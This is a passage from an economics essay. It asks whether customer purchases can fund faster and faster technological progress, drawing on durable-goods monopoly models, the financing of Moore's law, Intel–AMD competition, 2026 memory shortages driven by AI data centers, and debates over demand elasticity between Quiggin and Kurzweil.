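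This is close to the funding objection, but Dhebar's monopolist still has money for research. It holds back because going faster would hurt its own market. The lack of an equilibrium is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means that the model gives no consistent prediction, not that it predicts sales would stop.

Two years later, in *Speeding High-Tech Producer, Meet the Balking Customer*, Dhebar described the same problem from experience. In the mid-1980s he had bought a Honda Civic and an IBM personal computer at about the same time, each for $6,000 to $7,000. He drove the car for eleven years and sold it for just under a third of what he had paid. The computer lasted barely three years because it was no longer powerful enough for his software, monitor or colleagues, though it had not worn out. He practically had to give it away. He was glad to have replaced the Civic when he did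 because car prices were rising, but he put off buying another computer for as long as he could because computers kept getting cheaper and better.

This adds some burdens that the 1994 model leaves out. A new computer may need new software and a new printer, and its owner has to learn to use them all. Customers don't expect to repeat that investment for a long time, so they may resent a new version even when its price is fair. Dhebar points out in a note that better quality and longer warranties don't solve the problem, because they encourage people to keep the old version longer. Advertising may help, but it is expensive. Microsoft planned to spend $200 million on advertising and marketing for Windows 95 in the first year, according to a *Business Week* report that Dhebar cites.

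Manufacturers can also design products so that customers replace only the part that has improved. *Design Architecture and Introduction Timing for Rapidly Improving Industrial Products* finds that upgradable modules can reduce the need to slow innovation, because buyers no longer lose their entire earlier purchase. But buyers then have to trust the seller to keep making modules that fit. Krishnan and Ramachandran (2011), in *Integrated Product Architecture and Pricing for Managing Sequential Innovation*, show that a monopolist that cannot commit to future designs earns less, even if it can commit to future prices.

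### An equilibrium with one price for everyone

*Pricing for a Durable-Goods Monopolist Under Rapid Sequential Innovation* (Kornish, 2001) challenged the 1994 result. Kornish kept most of Dhebar's assumptions, including rapid improvement, but had the seller charge a single price in the second period, with no special upgrade price for people who own the first version. This removes the temptation that undermined the earlier plan. If owners and newcomers pay the same, a price low enough to attract the newcomers also reduces what the seller earns on every sale to an owner. The seller therefore prefers to keep the price up, and buyers can rely on the seller to do so.

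In her numerical example, a thousand buyers have valuations of the first version spread evenly from nothing to $1,000. The second version is worth two and a half times as much as the first to someone who owns neither version, and one and a half times as much to someone who already has the first. In equilibrium, the second version costs $750, and half the buyers purchase it.

The price of the first version depends on how soon the second will follow. The buyer in the middle values the two versions at $500 and $1,250. Waiting will bring this buyer a gain of $500 next period, which is worth $450 today at a discount factor of 0.9. To sell to this buyer now, the seller can therefore charge at most $50 for the first version. If no second version were coming, the best price would be $500.

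A shorter wait means a discount factor closer to 1, so the effect of speed can be read off by changing *δ*.

| Discount factor | Price of first version | Revenue from first version | Total revenue in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250 | $187,500 | $375,000 |
| 0.75 | $125 | $109,375 | $390,625 |
| 0.9 | $50 | $47,500 | $385,000 |
| 1 (no wait) | $0 | $0 | $375,000 |

Total revenue is highest at a discount factor of 0.75. Up to that point, launching the next version earlier raises revenue, but beyond it the monopolist would do better to delay, as Dhebar had argued. The total hardly changes, though, with a loss of only 4 percent even at the extreme. The larger change is in how much each version earns. The first version would have brought in $250,000 on its own, but at a discount factor of 0.9 it brings in less than a fifth of that.

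This matters more to the funding objection than whether an equilibrium exists. If the firm has to pay for the second version out of sales of the first, rapid improvement could leave it short of money even though the two versions together would earn plenty. An investor who understood the calculation could lend the difference. Kornish does not consider how the firm would fund the second version, because in her model it arrives at no cost to the seller.

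Buyers also have to believe that the seller will keep to a single price, since any seller would like to offer old customers a deal later. Kornish suggests that this is credible if nearly anyone can claim to have bought the first version, or if owners find it too hard to prove they did.

### Owners pay only for the improvement

Two periods may be too few to show the effects of a steady stream of new versions. Fishman and Rob (2000), in *Product innovation by a durable-good monopoly*, study a monopolist that repeatedly introduces better versions of a durable product. They find that it introduces them more slowly than would be best for society, unless it can shorten the life of its products or give discounts to repeat customers.

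The monopolist's customers already own a working product, so they will pay only for the improvement in a new model, and only for the time until the next model replaces it. Society gains more from the improvement than customers pay for it, because every later model includes it.

Suppose that each year of technological progress makes a new machine worth $400 a year more to its owner. If a firm releases a new model every two years, each model is worth $800 a year more than the last and stays current for two years. Ignoring interest, an owner of the last model will pay up to $1,600 to upgrade. If the firm releases a model every year instead, each is worth $400 a year more than the last and stays current for one year, so an owner will pay only up to $400. Doubling the rate of releases therefore cuts the firm's yearly revenue per customer from $800 to $400.

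If research goes twice as fast, so that each yearly model is worth $800 a year more than the last, owners will pay $800 for it. That brings yearly revenue back to $800 per customer, and the firm makes the same profit as before if each model costs half as much to develop.

Planned obsolescence, deliberately designing a product to have a short life, avoids this problem. If the old machine fails just as the new one appears, the customer will pay for everything the new machine does. Discounts for repeat customers may work because they make the present model more valuable by giving its owner the right to buy the next one cheaply. Fishman and Rob find that either method raises the monopolist's profit and increases the rate of new products to the social optimum.

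This is the opposite of Kornish's advice on discounts, probably because the two models assume different kinds of buyers. Fishman and Rob's buyers are all alike, so the seller has no less interested customers to attract later with a low price. In a real market, where buyers differ, a firm that offers upgrade discounts might gain in one way and lose in the other.

Other work on monopoly suggests that sellers introduce new products more readily than is in their own interest. Waldman (1996) points out that research on the next product reduces the value of the units a firm has already sold. The firm ignores that loss once it has the customers' money, but customers expect the loss and pay less to begin with. *Innovation and the Durable Goods Monopolist* describes a similar temptation for makers of packaged software, and proposes that they promise buyers the next version free. That these firms need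 a way to restrain themselves suggests that buyers' fear of obsolescence is not enough to hold research back.

### Renting and subscription

Renters have little reason to wait, because they own nothing that will become obsolete and can switch to the new model when it comes out. The buyer in the first example would pay up to $500 to rent today's machine for the year, whatever was coming next. A software subscription that includes new versions works the same way.

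In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable good competes with the units it has already sold, and has to keep cutting its price to find more buyers. It can avoid this by renting the good instead. Coase was writing about a product of fixed quality. When the product keeps improving, a monopolist that rents can raise the fee by the full value of each improvement and keep collecting it. In Fishman and Rob's model, the monopolist therefore innovates at the socially best rate when it rents and too slowly when it sells.

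When two firms compete, however, Fishman and Rob find in *Product Durability and Innovations* (1997) that renting makes innovation too fast, because each firm has to release new models early to keep its rival from getting there first. When firms sell their products instead, the old machines customers own slow this race, and society is better off.

The gap can be very large. Suppose the machine gains $400 in yearly value with each year of progress, a new model costs $1,000 per customer to develop, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm that rents out its machines needs only $50 a year in extra rent to justify the $1,000, because it will collect the increase indefinitely. Technology advances that far in about six and a half weeks, and competition forces the leading firm to launch a new model that often. A firm that sells its machines has to wait about nineteen months, until the improvement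 is large enough for owners to pay $1,000 for it.

The funding objection is about whether the faster rate can be paid for. In Fishman and Rob's model it can, although they think it is wasteful. The leading firm loses money on its first few products and earns it back on later ones, so it would need backers in the early years. Fishman and Rob also assume that making another copy costs nothing, which is nearly true of software, but a company that rented out physical computers could not replace all of them every six and a half weeks.

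Dhebar's constraint applies most strongly to equipment that customers buy outright. Firms have some freedom to lease instead, but some may not want to. *Competition in Durable Goods Markets* notes that makers of cars, photocopiers, personal computers and airplanes both lease and sell, and finds that a firm's best mix depends on how competitive its market is.

### Urgent needs, rivals and later versions

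Everyone in Dhebar's model can wait, and loses only one period's use by doing so. Some customers would lose far more than that. A firm that has just hired an accountant needs a computer now, and without one it would lose a year of the accountant's work. If that work is worth $20,000, the prospect of a better machine next year is no reason to go without a $1,500 one today. People whose computer has just broken are in a similar position. Waiting is easiest for those who already own something that works, who may be most of the customers in a mature market.

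A monopolist can also slow down without losing sales to anyone else. If a firm has rivals and holds back a better product to protect its current one, a competitor may release something similar first, roughly as Kaypro did to Osborne. Competition therefore makes Dhebar's constraint harder to obey and can lead to the kind of arms race that von Braun described.

The two-period models also assume that buyers have only one successor to wait for. When better machines keep coming, a buyer who waits this year has the same reason to wait next year, and would never own a computer. Sensible buyers instead decide how long to go between purchases, and faster progress can shorten that time.

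Suppose that new machines always cost $1,800 and that each year the best one on sale provides $400 more value per year than the last. An owner who replaces a machine every *T* years gets on average 200*T* dollars less value a year than someone who always has the latest, and spends 1,800/*T* dollars a year on machines. The total of lost value and spending is lowest when *T* is three years, which means spending $600 a year. If progress doubles to $800 a year, the best interval falls to about two years and one month, and spending rises to about $850 a year.

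In this case, faster improvement brings the industry more money from each customer. But when the pace of improvement doubles, spending rises by only about 41 percent, so the revenue available for each step of improvement falls by about 29 percent. The industry can keep up the faster pace if the cost of each step falls by at least as much.

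## The computer industry's upgrade cycle as a counter-example

Computers are the obvious counter-example to the funding objection, since buyers put up with rapid obsolescence for decades. Their purchases helped fund the doublings of Moore's law, which occurred roughly every two years. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) cites an estimate that processor performance has improved by a factor of about 400,000 since 1971.

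### How buyers paid for Moore's law

The first computers were so expensive that only a few buyers, such as the military, found them worth buying. A 2019 research brief by Thompson and Spanuth describes how the market grew. Chip makers invested in research and produced better chips at lower cost, more industries adopted computers, and the extra sales financed the next improvements. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technology" for products like this, which have so many uses that product improvements and market growth can sustain each other for decades.

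Software is an important part of this loop because new programs give people more reason to replace a working computer than a faster chip does. Programmers write for the machines on sale, and their programs run badly on older ones. People in the industry used to joke that "what Andy giveth, Bill taketh away", meaning that Bill Gates's Microsoft used up whatever speed Andy Grove's Intel provided. Dhebar's three-year-old computer, which still worked but could not run his software, was a typical result. New programs also made computers useful to people who had never owned one.

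Replacements and new uses both increased chip sales, which let chip makers spread the cost of a factory over more chips. They could then afford a more expensive factory that made better chips, and programmers could write more demanding software for those.

Buyers did not get the full benefit of each improvement, because more demanding programs used up some of the extra speed. This hardly matters for research funding, since a customer who replaces a computer just to keep doing the same work still pays for the new chip.

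### The growth in revenue that factories required

Chip makers joke about a "second law", which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or rises about 19 percent a year. To keep spending the same share of its revenue on factories, a company has to increase its revenue at the same rate.

The measured rise in factory costs is slower. Thompson and Spanuth put it at 11 percent a year over 25 years for the factory alone, and 13 percent including the cost of developing the manufacturing process. But the semiconductor market grew by only 5 percent a year between 1996 and 2016. The table shows how much the cost of a new factory rises relative to the market at that rate of market growth.

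| Yearly rise in factory cost | Time for the cost to double | Cost relative to market revenue after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6.6 years | 1.7 |
| 13% | 5.7 years | 2.1 |
| 19% | 4 years | 3.5 |

The industry coped largely by having fewer companies build the most advanced factories. In 2002 and 2003, 25 manufacturers had such factories. By about 2015, only four did, and one of them, GlobalFoundries, later announced that it would not develop the next generation.

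The chip industry's revenue in 2016 was $343 billion, and perhaps 30 percent of that, or about $103 billion, came from the most advanced chips. A factory for the next generation cost roughly $7 billion. If 25 companies had split the $103 billion equally, each would have received about $4 billion a year, less than the price of one factory. Four companies would have received about $26 billion each.

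Thompson and Spanuth find it very plausible that rising costs drove the others out. If so, more than twenty companies failed to earn enough to stay at the leading edge, much as the funding objection predicts, yet chips kept improving because the remaining companies took over their customers. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that the average company's market share grew by 14 percent a year, which, together with market growth, covered the rise in costs.

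An industry can only do this until one company is left. Thompson and Spanuth extended the same trends and calculated that some time between 2026 and 2032 there would be room for only one leading-edge manufacturer, and that building one factory for each new generation would cost as much as the whole industry earned. They argued that manufacturers would have to bring out new generations much more slowly before then, so they did not expect this to happen.

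Intel already dominated the market and could not grow much by taking customers from companies that left. Over about a decade, its fixed costs rose from 60 percent of its variable costs to more than 100 percent, even though it had recently slowed its release of new generations.

### Intel's competition with its own older chips

By 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel had to compete with the Intel chips that customers already owned as well as with AMD, its smaller rival. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied how this competition affected innovation from 1993 to 2004, when the two companies sold 95 percent of PC processors.

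Processor performance doubled about every seven quarters in those years, but consumers upgraded only every 3.3 years on average, skipping roughly every other doubling. When chips improved quickly, new machines pulled further ahead of the ones people owned, and sales and prices rose. Sales then fell, because the people most eager to upgrade had done so. Processors do not wear out, so Intel and AMD had to improve them again to bring customers back.

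Both companies spent a fairly constant share of revenue on research and development, averaging 11 percent at Intel and 20 percent at AMD. They released new products almost every quarter, but many of these were faster versions of an existing design. Over the twelve years, Intel sold 20 designs and AMD sold 10, each in about eight speeds. A design therefore had longer to earn back its cost than any single model did.

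Goettler and Gordon built a model of the market to find out what Intel would have done without a rival. Every quarter, consumers in the model compare the new processors with the one they own and with what they expect to be able to buy later. Each company chooses a price and a research budget. More research raises its chance of making its processor 20 percent faster by the next quarter.

The model has seven unknown quantities, such as how much buyers care about speed. Goettler and Gordon chose the values that most closely reproduced 15 features of the real market, including average prices, rates of improvement and research spending as a share of revenue. They then removed AMD from the model and ran it again.

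Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster. Intel would have charged about 50 percent more, and the higher margin would have given it more reason to persuade past customers to upgrade. Consumers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of faster improvement.

The result depends on how many sales are upgrades. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, Intel alone would have innovated less than Intel and AMD together, because it could have relied on newcomers for sales. Innovation also slows in the model if processors deteriorate with age, because customers then replace them sooner, even if the new ones are not much better.

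This complicates the argument that durable goods hold back research. Buyers who own a working machine can wait, as Dhebar stressed, but that also means a company cannot sell to them again without offering something better. (Fishman and Rob's monopolist innovated faster when its products had short lives, but those products were designed to fail just as the next one appeared. In Goettler and Gordon's model, processors decline steadily whether or not there is a successor.)

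The model also suggests that companies may keep innovating even when doing so lowers their combined profits. Intel and AMD together earned 13 percent less than they would have if neither had been able to innovate, while consumers gained enormously. This fits von Braun's comparison with an arms race. It also counts against the last step of the funding objection, since lower profits did not stop the research.

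A much faster pace would have been expensive. Intel alone would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies did together, for the 4.2 percent gain. A planner maximizing the total benefit to companies and consumers would have spent eight times as much as the two companies did, and processors would have improved 45 percent faster. These figures partly reflect an assumption that no company can advance by more than one 20 percent step a quarter, so they are weak evidence of what even larger budgets could achieve.

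Two other assumptions make research easier to fund in the model than in reality. The model assumes that companies can invest as much as will pay off in the long run, even if current sales don't cover it, and that the next 20 percent increase in processor speed costs the same however fast processors already are.

### More researchers for every doubling

In reality, each doubling has needed more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two things:

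growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as it did in the early 1970s. Since the pace of improvement was about the same, each researcher's productivity must have fallen to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The number of researchers grew by roughly 7 percent a year, and research spending grew faster because wages also rose.

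Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on this work, calls it odd to say that ideas are getting "harder" to find. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that it takes more people than the first did.

That complaint about the word is reasonable, but the researchers still cost as much. Funding depends on whether buyers also pay more for later doublings. Goettler and Gordon estimated that a buyer would pay $51 extra for four years' use of a processor that is 20 percent faster. In their model, this amount is the same at any starting speed. A doubling is nearly four such steps, so it is worth about $190 to the buyer, whether it is the fifth or the twenty-fifth.

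If that is roughly right, a doubling came to require 18 times as much research, while each customer was still willing to pay only the same amount for it. Companies could cover the difference only by selling to more customers or by spending a larger share of their revenue on research. Moore's law therefore depended on a growing market even though its pace never increased.

### Slower replacement and the move to specialized chips

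Progress in general-purpose processors slowed sharply after about 2004. Until then, engineers could make transistors faster by shrinking them, without the chip using more power for its size. When that stopped working, yearly performance gains fell from a peak of 48 percent, enough to double performance every 21 months. Between 2008 and 2013 they were about 8 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes nine years.

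Customers then kept their machines longer. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people had gone from replacing their PCs every four years to every five or six, Thompson and Spanuth report. Americans upgraded their smartphones every 23 months on average in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018. Although manufacturers were still launching new models every year, three in ten smartphones in Britain were at least 30 months old by 2023, according to a Deloitte study that Housley cites in *The tech hype-cycle is spinning ever faster*.

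If the number of owners stays the same, replacing PCs every five and a half years instead of every four cuts yearly PC sales by 27 percent, and the change in how often Americans upgrade their phones cuts phone sales by 26 percent.

A slowdown removes much of the reason to upgrade, so it may hurt a chip maker's finances even though each generation stays on sale for longer. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the loop can run in reverse: when chips improve more slowly, programmers create fewer programs with new abilities, fewer people buy new machines, and chip makers have less money for the next improvement. A company may therefore lose revenue by going too slowly as well as by going too fast.

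The slowdown also made it worthwhile to design specialized chips, which do fewer kinds of calculation than a general-purpose processor but do them much faster. A specialized chip made with the most advanced technology had fixed costs of about $80 million in 2018, and its developer had to recover them from a smaller market. How long the chip took to become worthwhile depended on how fast general-purpose processors were catching up.

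A specialized chip that starts out twice as fast as general-purpose chips loses its lead in 21 months if they improve by 48 percent a year, but in nine years if they improve by 8 percent. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialized chips a developer would need to make for them to be a better choice than a series of improving general-purpose ones.

| Initial speed advantage of the specialized chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
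|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The funding objection was largely correct for makers of specialized chips. General-purpose processors improved so rapidly that specialized chips became obsolete before their makers could recover the cost, so few people developed any except graphics chips. The money went instead to the processors that were improving fastest. The computer industry thus succeeded partly by drawing revenue away from alternatives. An economy-wide acceleration could not do the same, because it needs many technologies to improve at once.

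Once improvements in general-purpose processors slowed, large companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba invested in their own specialized chips. Thompson and Spanuth expect a "fragmenting cycle" in which each group of users that switches to specialized chips makes it harder to pay for better general-purpose processors, which gives others a reason to switch. Some users can't. Database calculations, for example, are poorly suited to specialized chips, and a scientist with an unusual problem may not need enough chips to justify designing one.

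But specialized chips can be made in the same advanced factories, and their buyers help pay for those factories. Users who switch from general-purpose processors take money away from the designers of those processors, but they may still be financing the next generation of manufacturing. The switch could therefore damage the loop less than the decline of general-purpose processors suggests.

### Data centers as the new customers

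By 2026, AI companies and their data center operators were competing with consumers for chips. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that AI customers had secured about half of the available memory chip production capacity. In the second quarter alone, average prices rose 47 percent for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 63 percent for the flash chips that store its files.

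PC shipments fell in the second quarter of 2026 after growing for nine quarters in a row, according to Gibson's *PC shipments tank as memory crunch bites* (2026). In the third quarter they fell by 20.1 percent from a year earlier, to 62.7 million. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes this to high prices, limited supply and the large stocks that sellers had built up early in the year to avoid price rises. Some of the fall was thus a smaller version of von Braun's trap, because sellers had moved purchases forward from later months.

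IDC's forecasts for the two kinds of device are as follows.

| Shipments | 2026 | Change from 2025 | 2027 | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 255 million | −13.9% | 227 million | −11.2% |
| Smartphones | 1.09 billion | −14% | 953 million | −12.6% |

These figures imply that people will keep their machines longer. PC shipments in 2027 would be 23 percent lower than in 2025. If the number of PCs in use stays the same and that level of sales continues, the average time between replacements will rise by about 30 percent, for example from five and a half years to seven. IDC expects a small recovery in 2028, when memory makers will have more capacity, so the change may not last.

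Revenue is holding up much better than shipments. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, forecast in August that the average phone would cost $581, 27.6 percent more than in 2025. Even with the 16.7 percent drop in shipments they expected at the time, total spending on phones would rise by about 6 percent. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports a forecast average price of $682 for 2027, which would raise spending by about another 2 percent. PC makers were also earning more from fewer machines (TechSpot, *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money*, 2026).

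The slump is therefore poor evidence that rapid progress drives customers away. People are buying fewer devices mainly because demand from data centers has raised the price of memory, and consumers who pay the higher prices are giving memory makers more money. People with little to spend are losing access. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

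The larger change is in who pays for the next generation of chips. Hundreds of millions of households and offices used to provide much of the money, but a growing share now comes from a small number of AI companies, whose orders depend on their own sales and on investors. This has kept chip production funded while consumer demand is weak, but it also makes the upgrade cycle depend on the finances of one industry.

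### Whether buyers would pay for shorter intervals

The history of computers disproves the simplest version of the funding objection, that products cannot pay for their successors if they become obsolete quickly. For decades, buyers skipped some generations of chips but still spent enough for chip makers to cover steeply rising costs, although many chip makers dropped out.

However, the objection to a singularity is about intervals that keep getting shorter, and in this industry they did not. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The pace then stayed roughly constant for decades before improvements in processor performance slowed. Kurzweil was right that more money went into computing as it became more cost-effective, but the work also became harder, which used up the extra money.

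It is hard to tell how much customers contributed to the steady pace. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a critic of the singularity, points out that chip makers adopted Moore's law as a road map and spent vast sums to meet it. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he thinks the law predicted the industry's development so well partly because it shaped that development. Companies that plan around a two-year schedule may keep to it even if buyers would have paid for something faster. Engineering difficulties could also have prevented faster progress, however much money was available.

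The research figures allow a rough estimate of what acceleration would have required. If the number of researchers has to grow by 7 percent a year just to keep doubling chip density every two years, each doubling takes about 14.5 percent more work than the one before. The table also assumes that twice as many researchers can do the work in half the time, which is optimistic because large teams get in each other's way. It compares ten doublings at a constant interval with ten in which each interval is 10 percent shorter than the last.

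| | Constant interval | Interval shrinks by 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by ten doublings | 20 years | 13 years |
| Length of the next interval | 2 years | about 8 months |
| Researchers then needed (start = 1) | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| Growth in researchers needed at the start | 7% a year | 13% a year |
| Growth in researchers needed by then | 7% a year | 41% a year |

A constant interval requires research funding to grow at a steady rate, which an expanding market can provide for a long time, but shrinking intervals require the growth rate itself to keep rising. The chip industry's revenue grew by 5 percent a year over two decades, and nothing in its history shows customers increasing their spending by close to 41 percent a year for long. Better research tools could reduce the number of researchers needed, but they would have to improve fast enough to offset both the harder problems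 and the shorter intervals.

Buyers' habits also suggest that consumer demand could limit the pace of improvement. When performance doubled every 21 months and people upgraded every 40 months, about half of all owners bought a new machine during each doubling. If performance doubled every month and people still upgraded every 40 months, only one owner in forty would buy a new machine during each doubling.

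People would probably upgrade more often than that. In the earlier example of an owner who balances the cost of a new machine against the value of having the latest one, the best time between purchases is inversely proportional to the square root of the pace of improvement. If progress became 21 times as fast, the owner would upgrade about every nine months instead of every 40 and spend between four and five times as much each year. But the industry would have to fund 21 doublings in the time it used to fund one, so its revenue per doubling would fall by nearly four-fifths. It could still cover its costs if the cost of a doubling fell by the same proportion, but under Moore's law that cost rose.

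## Whether spending grows as technology gets cheaper

When computing gets cheaper, extra revenue comes from owners who upgrade more often, people who could not afford it before, and existing customers who find new uses for it. Whether the industry's total revenue rises or falls depends on how strongly all these buyers respond to the lower price.

### How spending responds to price

Economists measure that response by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the elasticity is *e* at every price. If the price falls by a factor of *k*, people buy *k*ᵉ times as much. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so it changes by a factor of

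*k*ᵉ / *k* = *k*ᵉ⁻¹

With an elasticity of 2, halving the price makes people buy four times as much and spend twice as much. With an elasticity of exactly 1, they spend the same amount at any price. The table applies the rule to a thousandfold fall in price, which takes about 20 years if the price halves every two years.

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 3% of the starting level |
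| 0.9 | 500 times as much | Half |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times as much | Double |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | 32 times as much |

People use far more computing in every row, but at an elasticity of 0.9 the industry loses half its revenue. The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 matters this much only because the price falls so far. If the price only halved, spending would change by about 7 percent in either case.

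Technology companies tend to spend a fairly steady share of their revenue on research, as Intel and AMD did, so research budgets should change by about the same factor as revenue. An industry with $100 billion in sales that spends 15 percent on research starts with a research budget of $15 billion. After the thousandfold fall in price, that budget is $7.5 billion at an elasticity of 0.9, $30 billion at 1.1 and about $474 billion at 1.5.

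An elasticity just above 1 is not enough to sustain a constant pace, because research gets harder. In the earlier estimate for Moore's law, each doubling took about 14.5 percent more work than the one before. If each doubling also halves the price, spending grows by a factor of 2ᵉ⁻¹ per doubling, where e is the elasticity. To keep a constant pace, this factor has to reach 1.145, which requires an elasticity of about 1.2. For each doubling to take 10 percent less time than the last, the industry needs 1.27 times as many researchers as it had for the previous doubling, which requires an elasticity of about 1.35. Rising pay for researchers would raise both thresholds, and better research tools would lower them.

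This is more favorable to acceleration than the funding objection suggests. If the elasticity stayed above 1.35, sales could pay for shorter and shorter intervals, because spending would grow faster as prices fell faster. But the calculation assumes that buyers respond to each price cut at once. They need time to hear about a new use, write software for it and rearrange their work, so the elasticity over a month is usually much lower than over ten years. If prices halved every month, buyers might still be responding to price cuts from several years earlier. The objection is therefore strongest where progress is fast relative to how quickly people find uses for it.

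### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who blogs as John Q, applied the elasticity of demand to the whole economy in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), a response to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Quiggin thought much of the book was nonsense but took its appeal to Moore's law seriously, and he considered what a thousandfold improvement in computers over the following twenty years could mean.

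One possibility was that computers would keep doing mostly the same things, very fast and at almost no cost. Computing would then contribute less and less to economic growth. Productivity growth in the rest of the economy had been slowing for decades, so the whole economy might almost stop growing.

The other possibility was that digital technology would take over more and more of what people produce, as it had with photography and music, and that each activity would then improve at the pace of computers. Quiggin's example was communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades before jumping to about 70 percent a year around 1990, at least for anything that could be digitized. He wrote that a few years of growth at that rate across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's singularity.

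Which of the two applies depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Growth can continue at its usual rate of around 3 percent only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Economists call this a "knife-edge" result because only one value of a key number is consistent with stable growth. Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot".

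The threshold at an elasticity of 1 is less sharp than it sounds, because an economy slightly above it could look stable for several decades. Suppose that computing starts at 5 percent of all spending and that the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else follows the elasticity rule. Computing would then take about 85 years to reach half of all spending at an elasticity of 1.1, but only 17 years at 1.5.

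Quiggin also suggested a reason why the elasticity might stay near 1. Many problems may turn out to be like weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponential growth in computation. He said he still had to work this idea through, but a simple version supports him. Let *C* be the amount of computing a customer buys and *p* its price, and suppose that every doubling of *C* is worth the same to the customer, so that its value is *v* ln *C*. The customer buys until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

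*v* / *C* = *p*, and therefore *pC* = *v*

The customer spends the amount *v* regardless of price, so the elasticity is exactly 1. Similarly, in Goettler and Gordon's model of processor buyers, a 20 percent gain in speed is worth the same to a buyer at any starting speed. With customers like these, revenue can grow only if there are more of them or they find new uses that raise *v*.

The two possibilities also depend on Moore's law continuing regardless of sales. That is doubtful if the elasticity is below 1, because chip makers with shrinking revenue would cut research. Nearly free computing might then take much longer than twenty years to arrive.

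Readers disagreed with Quiggin in both directions. One thought the elasticity had to be well above 1, because computing had grown from a few government machines in the 1940s to something in every car and phone. Others doubted that more power would lead to more useful work. One pointed out that speeding up the easy part of a task soon stops helping if the rest is hard to speed up. Another complained that computers had become vastly faster since the 1980s and still could not recognize ordinary speech. Computers can now do this, so speech recognition is an example of a use that took decades to appear and then created a great deal of demand.

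### Kurzweil's evidence that demand keeps up

Kurzweil (2007) reported that spending on information technology of every kind had grown by 18 percent a year for 45 years, after inflation, even though the price of a given amount of computing was halving every year. He said economists expected the falling price to reduce the industry's revenue because people would not keep doubling their consumption every year, but consumption had more than doubled each year.

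His explanation was that new uses appear suddenly once the price is low enough. Fifteen years earlier, an iPod would have cost $10,000 and nobody would have bought one. He expected the same to happen with genome sequencing when the price fell to $1,000 per genome.

If the price halves and spending rises by 18 percent, the elasticity is about 1.24. So Kurzweil and Quiggin gave similar accounts of the past, although they expected very different futures. Growth of 18 percent a year also produces a 1,700-fold increase over 45 years, which is strong evidence that cheap computing did not leave its makers short of revenue.

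The 1.24 figure probably overstates the effect of price. Population and incomes also grew over those 45 years, so people would have spent more on computing even at a constant price. If population and income growth account for 3.5 percentage points of the yearly growth, the elasticity drops to about 1.19. For chips whose price halved with every doubling, either value would be roughly enough to pay for doublings at a constant pace, but not for doublings at intervals that shrink by 10 percent each time.

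Kurzweil also projected that information technology would make up most of the economy in the 2020s. If it had done so while still growing at 18 percent a year, the whole economy would be growing by at least 9 percent a year, even if the rest of it did not grow at all. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares his economic claims with the record. In 2001 he wrote that the economy could grow faster than 3.5 percent a year. From 2002 to 2024, American growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

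In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil argued that economic statistics miss much of the value of new technology. MIT paid $3.1 million for a computer he used as a student, and all of that counted toward economic output. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, but it adds only the few hundred dollars its buyer pays. Many digital services are free and barely count. He estimated that social media brought American users over $1 trillion in benefits a year, but added only about $36 billion in advertising revenue to measured output.

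He may be right about the benefit, but his defense concedes much of the argument about funding. If the estimates are correct, the companies receive less than four cents for every dollar of value they create. FAI points out that the government cannot tax value that never appears as a transaction, and a company cannot spend it on research either. Companies might capture some of it with more precise pricing, for instance by charging each customer a different amount. The essay also offers a simpler explanation for the missing growth, which is that people value each tenfold improvement in computing less than the one before.

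### Products that become good enough

Vipul Naik examined this possibility for individual products in *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (Naik, 2014), an essay he wrote on the forum LessWrong while doing contract work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He noted that most discussions of Moore's law dealt with what engineers could do, and asked whether customers would give companies enough reason to keep investing.

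Naik suggested that exponential progress best fits an account of demand in which people always want more in proportion to what they have. Someone who can buy 1 gigabyte for a dollar wants 3, and someone who can buy 100 wants 300. Each improvement of the same proportion would then be as valuable as the last. This resembles the customer who spends *v* at any price.

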